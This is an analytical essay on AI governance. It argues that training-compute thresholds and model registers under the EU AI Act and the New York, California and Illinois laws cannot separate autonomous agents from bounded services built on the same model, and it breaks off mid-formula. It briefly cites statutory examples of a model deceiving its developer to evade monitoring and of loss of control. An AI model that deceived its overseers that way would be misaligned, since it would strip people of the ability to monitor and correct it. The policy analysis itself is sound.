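# Training-compute controls and the difference between AI agents and AI services

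## Background: agents, bounded services and the models they share

Training-compute controls are rules that apply to AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. Several laws and treaty proposals include them. AI systems can also be sorted by what they do. Some carry out a specified task on request and then stop. Others pursue goals over many steps and in many fields, choosing their own actions, and much of the fear of losing control over AI concerns these systems. The two ways of sorting can give different results because the same trained model can power both kinds of system.

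Suppose two firms download the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The first firm is a translation bureau that puts the model behind a web form. A customer pastes in a contract in Portuguese, the model produces an English version, and the job is over. The second firm gives the model a browser, an email account, a payment card and a standing instruction to find new business. Its assistant works through the night, writes to strangers, buys advertising and decides each morning what to try next. Neither firm has trained anything and their copies of the model are identical, so an inspector could not tell from the model's full training history which firm was which.

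### From base model to working system

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its first and largest training run uses an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. The result, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it naturally continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what a user wants.

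Developers therefore follow with post-training, any further training of a base model. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that led to success. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to act over many steps. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

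Inference means running the finished model to produce output, with its parameters fixed. The model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

The last component is the scaffold, ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a search query. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop can run for three rounds or thirty thousand. In every round the model turns one piece of text into another, as it does for the translation bureau, so much of what makes the second firm's system an agent is the loop and the permissions the firm has granted it.

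### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For language models the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor 6 comes from the two passes that training makes for every token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, hence 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much, hence another 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller items, such as the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text.

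Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, those a given token passes through. Training a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters and 100 billion active ones on the same 10 trillion tokens also comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count in the formula would overstate this figure tenfold.

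Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the translation bureau's customer submits 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the job takes roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and about 15 billion such jobs would take as much computation as training did. An assistant that processes 10 million tokens a day uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP daily, five thousand times as much as one translation but still a tiny fraction of the training run. C includes neither the translation's computation nor the assistant's.

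### Bounded services and general agents

The services terminology comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer and theorist who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his usage, as summarized in the glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* on the discussion forum LessWrong, an AI service delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agentic general AI pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. This contrast combines several properties that can occur separately in practice, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

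| Dimension | Bounded service | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the goal | One specified task, such as translating a contract | Broad aims in many fields, such as making a business grow |
| Length of action | One step or a few, within a fixed budget of time and computation | Many steps, over days or with no set end |
| Access to tools | None, or only what the task needs | Wide: browser, code, email, money, other AI systems |
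| Who starts and stops it | A request starts it and completion stops it | It works from standing instructions, sets its own subtasks and carries on until someone intervenes |

The differences in every row are matters of degree, and there is no step at which a service plainly becomes an agent. A self-driving car plans, acts in the world and responds to surprises, yet it has one job and stops at the destination. A programming assistant that works alone on a large code base for a day has a bounded goal, but it takes a long series of actions and has fairly broad tools. A customer-service system may have a narrow goal and never switch off. A longer time limit or one more password can be enough to move any of these systems toward the right-hand column.

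In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that people in the field agree on many clear cases of agents but have no sharp definition. He was inclined to use the word for a system that plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed toward goals. By that test, many useful services, such as autonomous cars, are agents. A translation system is not an agent, however much it knows about chemistry or human motives, because it only maps one string of characters to another. The example works well for translation systems but is less helpful as a test of models, because the language model inside the second firm's assistant also maps strings to strings.

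### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The full proposal followed in January 2019 in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of some two hundred pages. Much of the earlier writing on advanced AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), had centered on a single powerful agent that rewrites itself to become more intelligent and pursues its goals at humanity's expense. Drexler (2019) argued that such an agent is one possible product of AI and should not be equated with AI itself.

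Drexler's argument starts with the research and development that produces AI systems. This work consists of tasks such as designing networks, tuning them, testing them and finding out what users want. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too, and better AI then speeds up the development of better AI. The feedback runs through many tools and laboratories, and no single system needs to modify itself or have goals of its own. Carried far enough, the process yields what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a range of services that grows toward covering every task, including the development of new services. On this view, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection, and agents are one class of product it can supply.

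Translation is again the main example. Drexler describes it as a bounded, episodic task that would still benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. If developers optimize a translator for both quality and efficiency, it uses all that knowledge to translate, and any computation spent on something else is waste. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and a narrow job, which complicates any attempt to judge its purpose from how much it knows.

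The report is partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler thought that AI development already followed the services pattern, and he recommended that developers deliberately keep to it, since he saw no compelling value that a general agent could add. But he did not think services would be safe by default. Without constraints, people could use them to build the autonomous, self-modifying agents that worried Bostrom. People might well release adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as a system told to maximize money, and Drexler called these cases particularly difficult. He also warned that services coupled together could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, because there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

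One can use these claims to argue for restricting general agents while leaving the rest of AI alone. If services can supply nearly everything people want from AI, restricting open-ended agents gives up little. It also guards against a danger that services make easier to create. Drexler, however, emphasized defense. He expected powerful services to arrive before powerful agents, and wanted societies to use the interval to rehearse attacks, put well-resourced security systems in place, and monitor the physical capabilities of actors they could not trust. In *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Scott Alexander took him to assume that somebody would eventually build a dangerous general agent, and to hope that mature services could contain it by then.

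The case for restricting agents relies on a weak premise, that agents add little beyond what services offer. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, writes that Drexler has little to say about when people would want agents (*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, 2026). A business that wants its inbox handled, its suppliers chased and its prices adjusted overnight may find one agent more convenient than a dozen services that wait for instructions. Where such demand is strong, a restriction deprives people of something useful and gives them a reason to evade it, so enforcers need a way to recognize an agent.

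### The foundation-model criticism

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. In the years that followed, developers began to build services by adapting foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models trained on broad data at scale that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

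Matthew Barnett based the main criticism of Drexler on this change. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) wrote that the 2019 report gave the impression that each task in the economy would have its own model, trained from scratch with the least computation needed, so that automation would spread from cheap tasks to expensive ones. This approach is tolerable when training is cheap, but very wasteful when adequate performance takes 10^25 FLOP. In Barnett's invented example, automating ten tasks separately at $1 trillion each costs $10 trillion. With a general model that costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task, the same ten tasks cost just over $1 trillion, and each further task adds only $1 billion. Barnett concluded that a few firms would supply the base models, and that most important AI systems would be derived from one of these models and inherit its faults.

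Barnett allowed that Drexler might not have intended to give this impression, and the criticism only partly applies to the report. It discusses translators trained on very broad text, and describes future systems as differentiated but not necessarily narrow. But Drexler also expected services such as theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to be "substantially distinct computational systems", and on that point the criticism holds. The difference between distinct systems and a shared model matters a great deal for regulation. If each service had needed its own training run, regulators could have learned much about what the system was for from the record of that run (its data, objective and size). With a foundation model, the expensive run comes first, and the choice to make it a translator or an autonomous assistant comes later and is often made by someone other than the developer.

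The comments under Barnett's post show how hard it is to classify such a model. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was just a bounded service and in that respect matched what Drexler had described. One commenter replied that OpenAI sold it as a service for reasons of business strategy, which had little to do with its underlying nature, and that things were moving toward agents. Both can be right, because Barnett was describing the product and the commenter was describing what the model inside it could become.

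Drexler has since admitted that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models, but he still holds to the broader picture. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he treats generality as a specialized role, in which large models interpret requests and hand work to smaller expert models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), he likewise interprets the industry's new "agentic" products as workflows that organize bounded tasks. He grants that people may build agents with open-ended goals, but sees no task, ambitious or narrow, that requires them. This shows that capable AI can take the form of services. It does not guarantee that buyers will keep it in that form, and the second firm in the example has already chosen not to.

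His later work also bears on compute limits. If developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, the formula makes training compute grow with the square of model size, so a model one-tenth as large needs one-hundredth of the computation. Drexler calculates that with the computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 of 5 billion. He therefore expects restrictions on computation to "lose force", and notes that a model specialized in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. His arithmetic is sound but covers only computation. Drexler concedes that expert knowledge and coordination have been scarcer, and that training one model on everything has worked better than expected. Many specialized models are also adaptations of a large base model, so they often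 still depend on a costly training run.

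## What training-compute thresholds and model registers record

Because adapted models still depend on a costly base run, lawmakers have based their rules on that run. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model, or the company that trained it, falls under special rules. To apply one, a developer must also know which operations count, over what period, and whose computation goes into the total. The results go into model registers, which are official lists to which developers must report their models or themselves.

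### What the European Union counts

The lowest threshold now in use comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative. A model built solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. These exceptions depend on what the model can do rather than how it is used, so a translation bureau that uses a general-purpose model for a single task is still using a general-purpose model.

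The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can try to show that the model is less capable than presumed.

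For the 10^25 threshold, the provider adds up all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the large pre-training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not public. The computation used to generate discarded data also counts, so if a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the total includes the computation for all 100. By the same logic, the total should include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, though they are not on the Commission's list.

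The provider may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If it trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, it may also leave out the larger model's original training. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from computation that isn't counted in its total.

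Providers can use the 6 × N × D estimate or work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in the other formula), L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the fraction of that speed achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses 989 trillion for H. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have crossed the threshold.

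Providers plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before training begins and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25. A provider whose estimate is below that threshold must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release.

### When another company modifies the model

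All further training by the original provider belongs to the same model, however much it changes the model's behavior. As Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out, only outside companies can create a new model in this sense. The Commission's test for them is

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computation spent on the modification and C_orig the training compute of the original model. A company that passes this test becomes the provider of the modified model, with documentation duties limited to its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

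The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to become a provider. Fine-tuning all its parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of that. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold, and called it primarily forward-looking. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without becoming providers.

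If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The substitute can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If the 6 × 10^24 model's training compute were secret, the modifier's limit would drop from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, sixty times lower.

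The AI Act's first major revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI signed in July 2026, left these figures unchanged. It postponed many rules on high-risk systems but did not amend Article 51, which contains the 10^25 presumption. The Commission can adjust that figure as technology changes. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The one-third rule has weaker legal standing than the presumption because it appears only in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

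### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's presumption. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". Because integer operations are included, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by using a different kind of arithmetic. The total also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. California's SB 53 has the same rule, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

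Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as modeled in significant part on the other two, so later training probably counts there too. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

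| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^23 (general-purpose, by guideline); 10^25 (presumed systemic risk) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count toward 10^25; an outside modifier has the one-third test | Count | Count | Probably count |
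| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |

In New York, any frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and register with the state. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model of any size and have only the first two duties.

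New York's law is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. A frontier model's compute total includes the original training run, even if another company paid for it. But the definition of a frontier *developer* refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, a startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is working with a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, because it has used only a small fraction of that compute itself.

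An earlier version of the act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended act, which the governor signed in March 2026, has no such clause.

The incident rules come closest to describing agents. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is far shorter than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Reportable incidents in New York include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Future of Privacy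 Forum's *California's SB 53* lists similar risks in the California law. An agent might do these things, but developers report them only after they happen, and no state requires developers to list beforehand the agents running on their models.

### The rescinded federal order

The states took their figure from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports covered the training, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

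The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power, if the machines were in one data center and connected by a fast network. At the Commission's figure for the H100, such a cluster would contain about 101,000 of the chips. Running at 40 percent of its peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

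The threshold of 10^26 operations measured the total computation in a completed or planned training run. Clusters had a separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which measured computing capacity that the owner could use for training, for serving millions of translation requests or for running assistants around the clock. Under the cluster rule, the government would have learned where large amounts of computation were possible, including places where nobody was training anything. The rule did not require owners of existing clusters to report how they used each machine from day to day.

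### What goes into a register entry

The information a developer must record is spread across several documents. In the EU, the notification is brief, and officials can obtain the technical documentation on request. In New York, the registration covers the company, and the developer publishes a separate report on each model.

| Document | Main contents |
|---|---|
| EU notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Estimated compute to two significant figures; the method of estimation; any arguments against the classification |
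| EU technical documentation | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources, energy consumption |
| EU documentation for companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, types of input and output, instructions and tools for integration |
| New York disclosure statement | The developer's names and addresses, major owners, three contact persons |
| New York transparency report | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use; for large developers, also summaries of risk assessments |

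Providers also send the EU reports of serious incidents and, if they follow the voluntary code of practice, a safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company is responsible for each of these documents, so officials have someone to question when a model causes trouble. Defenders of thresholds value thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention, and the compute figure works reasonably well for this.

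The standard entries leave out most of what happens after release. They do not list the businesses that run the model or describe the scaffold each has written. They do not record which accounts and passwords a particular copy has, how long it works before a person checks the result, or how much computation it uses for inference.

### Whether an official could recognize an agent

Suppose the open-weight model behind both the translation bureau and the autonomous business assistant took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and an official in Brussels assembles its complete EU file. The notification gives that figure and explains how the provider calculated it. The technical documentation describes the network, the data and the electricity used. The provider lists the intended tasks as "translation, drafting, programming and use of software tools".

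The official now knows that the model is powerful and probably suitable for an agent, but that description fits both businesses equally well. Neither business has filed its own entry, because neither has trained a model, and the provider may not know that they exist. Even if the owner of the assistant fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples of successful sales campaigns, that company remains outside the provider rules under the one-third rule.

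A more specific file would help somewhat. The Commission advises a provider that contests its model's classification to describe the "expected tool use", and New York's transparency report must state the model's intended uses. If a developer writes that its model is for autonomous work on large software projects, an official can reasonably expect it to be used in agents. But this statement is only the developer's forecast, and customers may use the model differently. The EU notification is even weaker evidence of use because the provider may have to send it before training starts.

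The official is better placed when the model's provider also sells the finished product. Under the revised Article 75 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it can question a developer about an agent that the developer offers. National authorities generally still supervise systems that other companies build on the same model. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies a testing body is competent to assess, but this list does not create a register of agents.

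The EU is also setting up a database of finished AI products and their purposes, sorted by field of use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in these fields apply from December 2027. A program that ranks job applicants would belong in the database whether it scored one résumé on request or spent weeks searching for candidates by itself. The assistant that writes to strangers and buys advertising would probably not appear there, because finding new customers is not one of the listed high-risk uses.

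## The argument that a training threshold cannot separate agents from services

The official in Brussels could not tell the translation bureau from the business assistant, and a more diligent official with the same file could not have either. The argument for this has four premises.

1. One base model can support both a bounded service and a general agent.
2. The further training that turns a base model into an agent is small next to the base run, or costs no more than the further training that turns it into a service.
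3. Training-compute thresholds and model registers depend only on the quantity of training.
4. A rule that depends only on a quantity cannot separate two classes that have the same quantity.

If all four premises are true, no training threshold can separate agents from services. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about how developers build AI systems, premise 3 describes the law, and premise 4 is a matter of logic.

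### How firm the premises are

Premise 1 is widely accepted, even by people who hope to build AI that is not an agent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that a language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own, but "can easily be given goal-directedness" by a scaffold, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the large general training run builds knowledge of the world, and later tuning shapes how the model acts on it. The premise holds if the models people worry about can serve as both agents and services, even if not every model makes a good agent.

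Premise 2 has two halves because the first may not stay true. Training an agent from a finished base model is now routine enough that *Singularity-Bench* (2026) uses it as a test exercise, and *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes adding about 200 billion tokens of such training to an existing Qwen model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of the base run's computation. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much computation as its base run. Those figures are two years old, and developers have since come to rely more on post-training.

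The second half of Premise 2 covers this change. Suppose one laboratory spends 10^25 FLOP training a model to run a business, and another spends 10^25 FLOP training the same model to prove theorems on request. Both use the same large amount of compute, but the first produces an agent and the second a service. The premise fails only if agents regularly need much more additional training than services do.

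Premise 3 is accurate for thresholds but only roughly true of registers. Register entries also describe the model and its intended uses, but in the Brussels file those details fitted both businesses equally well. When the European Commission designates a model below 10^25 FLOP, it may also consider how many people use it, but a large number of users doesn't show that the model is used as an agent, since they may all be using it to translate letters.

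### Four systems with one figure

Premise 4 is easiest to see by comparing several systems that run on the same model. The four systems below run on identical copies of the open-weight model from the Brussels example. Training that model took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of the firms has trained it further.

| System | What it does | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
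| Translation form | Turns one contract into English and stops | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Résumé scorer | Grades one application on request | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Programming assistant | Works alone for a day on one code base | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Business assistant | Looks for new customers every night until someone stops it | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The translation form and the résumé scorer are plainly services, the business assistant is plainly an agent, and the programming assistant is somewhere between. Wherever a legislature set the threshold, all four would fall on the same side of it. More elaborate rules would not separate them either. For example, a scale of duties that rose smoothly with compute would assign all four the same duties.

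A little further training hardly changes this. Let B be the compute of the base run, P_a the further training for an agent and P_s the further training for a service. If one developer does all the work and all of it counts, a threshold T separates the agent from the service only when

B + P_s ≤ T < B + P_a

If the service needs no further training and the agent needs further training equal to 1 percent of B, the 10^25 threshold separates them only when the base run used between about 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the agent needs 14 percent, the base run could have used as little as 8.8 × 10^24. Outside that narrow range, both systems are above the threshold or both are below it. Within the range, a translator given as much further training as the agent would also cross the threshold.

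### When agents use larger models on average

A real market contains many models, and agents might be more common on the large ones. A threshold could then carry some information about agency even though it fails for any single model. How much it carries depends on two shares: t, the share of agents that run on models above the threshold, and f, the share of services that do. The agents below it, a share of 1 − t, are false negatives. The services above it are false positives. Learning that a system's model is above the threshold changes the odds that the system is an agent as follows:

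odds afterward = odds beforehand × t / f

If agents and services use the same mix of models, t equals f at every threshold and the odds do not move.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 agents and 900 services, and that agents do favor larger models.

| Threshold | Agents above | Services above | Agents missed | Agents as a share of systems above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 60 | 270 | 40 | 18% |
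| 10^26 | 20 | 45 | 80 | 31% |

At 10^25, an agent is twice as likely as a service to be above the threshold, yet more than four in five of the systems above it are services. Raising the threshold to 10^26 increases the share of agents among the systems above it, but puts another 40 agents below it. A ratio of two or four could help an inspector decide where to look first for agents, but would be of little use to a court deciding whether a particular firm was running one.

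There is good reason to expect some correlation between training computation and a model's usefulness as an agent. If a task has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 37 percent of its attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes about 90 percent. A firm that wants an agent to work through the night therefore gains a lot from a slightly better model, and better models have usually taken more computation to train. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that more dangerous plans need more computation, so the risk from agents should grow with computation.

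Other pressures have the opposite effect. The business assistant uses thousands of times as many tokens in a day as a single translation, so its owner has a strong reason to choose the smallest model that can do the job. That may well be a distilled model, whose official compute total can be low for its ability. The translation bureau may want the largest model it can afford, because broad knowledge helps in translating a hard contract. The correlation between compute and agency is probably positive for the most capable agents. It could be close to zero for agents in general, and there is no correlation among systems that share a model.

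### Thresholds as a first filter

In the best-known defense of thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that they should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models for reporting and testing. They do not claim that thresholds can classify anything. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Because each of these links is imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They want the test results, not the FLOP figure, to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

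Heim and Koessler were partly answering the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned compute as a measure of risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. They accept that the measure is crude, but think it has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the data or the model's design. A compute threshold also spares small firms, since at the prices they assumed, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental alone, far more than a translation bureau could afford. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, takes much the same position and calls the threshold a trigger for further scrutiny.

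This defense is sound and compatible with all four premises. A filter for dangerous models can also miss many agents and still work, because a small model that reorders printer paper doesn't need a safety framework, however independently it works.

Evaluating the models that pass the filter does not separate agents from services either. Heim and Koessler want the developer to evaluate a model once it has passed the threshold, using fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out its full abilities. Suppose the evaluators find that the model in the table can work toward a goal for a week without help. This finding is important, but it is as true of the translation bureau's copy as of the business assistant's, because it is about the model. To tell the four firms apart, someone must examine the systems they have built.

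Heim and Koessler allow for this argument when they say that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on training compute, and that rules for applications should usually depend on the type of application. Their comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act also supports it. The Act uses a similarly simple numerical filter, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but that number measures a service in operation, whereas a FLOP figure measures training that ended before the service began.

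### Capping the base model

Another objection is that a training threshold could limit agents even though it cannot identify them. If a treaty banned training models above some amount of compute, nobody could build an agent on such a model.

Heim and Koessler provide the main support for this, though they were writing about where to set reporting thresholds. They cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They doubt that it could let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones, and note that some enhancements work better on models that are already large. On those estimates, an enhanced system under a cap of 10^25 FLOP could perform like an unenhanced model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would still limit performance, but much more loosely.

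The cap would also have to keep falling as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. That is four doublings in three years, a factor of 16, so a cap of 10^25 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 to hold capability at the same level. A cap on new training also would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

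Even with these leaks, the objection that a training threshold cannot separate agents from services holds. A strict cap would weaken the strongest possible agents, but it would also weaken the strongest translators, theorem provers and medical advisers, since they share the base models. Someone who thinks all very capable AI is too dangerous will accept that loss, but someone who follows Drexler and wants powerful services without open-ended agents would lose much of what the policy was meant to protect. None of the laws in the previous section imposes such a cap. Developers above their thresholds take on duties but may continue training.

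### Scientist AI as a test case

One research program could, in principle, make premise 1 false. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to be highly intelligent without being an agent. If training could produce a model fit only for services, the training record would show what the model was for.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divided agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals. Bengio set up the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. The system's core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and returns 0.05.

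The training differs from that of an ordinary language model in its data and its objective. Developers rewrite the data so that a contested claim appears as a fact about who made it. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote those words, and the model has to infer separately whether they are true. The objective rewards the model only for matching the probabilities that the evidence supports. The training may never reward a prediction for what happens after someone reads it, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers would modify the same kind of data they use for today's advanced models.

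The 2025 paper's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's next action would do harm. Its long-term plan is to train a Scientist AI from scratch, whose accuracy and safety are supposed to improve as compute increases. The paper also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A full Scientist AI would therefore probably exceed any threshold that the most capable agents exceed. A regulator who treated the threshold as a sign of agency would then misclassify it as an agent, even though it is designed not to be one.

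LawZero's short-term plan produces an even closer match in training compute. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero would start from open-source models, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. If LawZero fine-tuned the model in the table, the guardrail and the business assistant it supervised would have almost the same training compute.

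Scientist AI can also become part of an agent. The 2025 paper warns that a user could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the results into the next question. A programmer could also do it without asking about agents at all. Let Q be the model's probability estimate, x a description of the present situation and G the statement that the firm will gain customers this month. The software lists some possible actions and picks

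a* = the action a with the highest Q(G | x, do(a))

where do(a) means "supposing the firm takes action a". The software carries out a*, adds the outcome to x and starts again. The model only ever estimates probabilities. The goal is a line in the program around it, which the programmer can change in a minute with no further training.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are explicit about this. They argue that their method is unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden goals, and derive the bound

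probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

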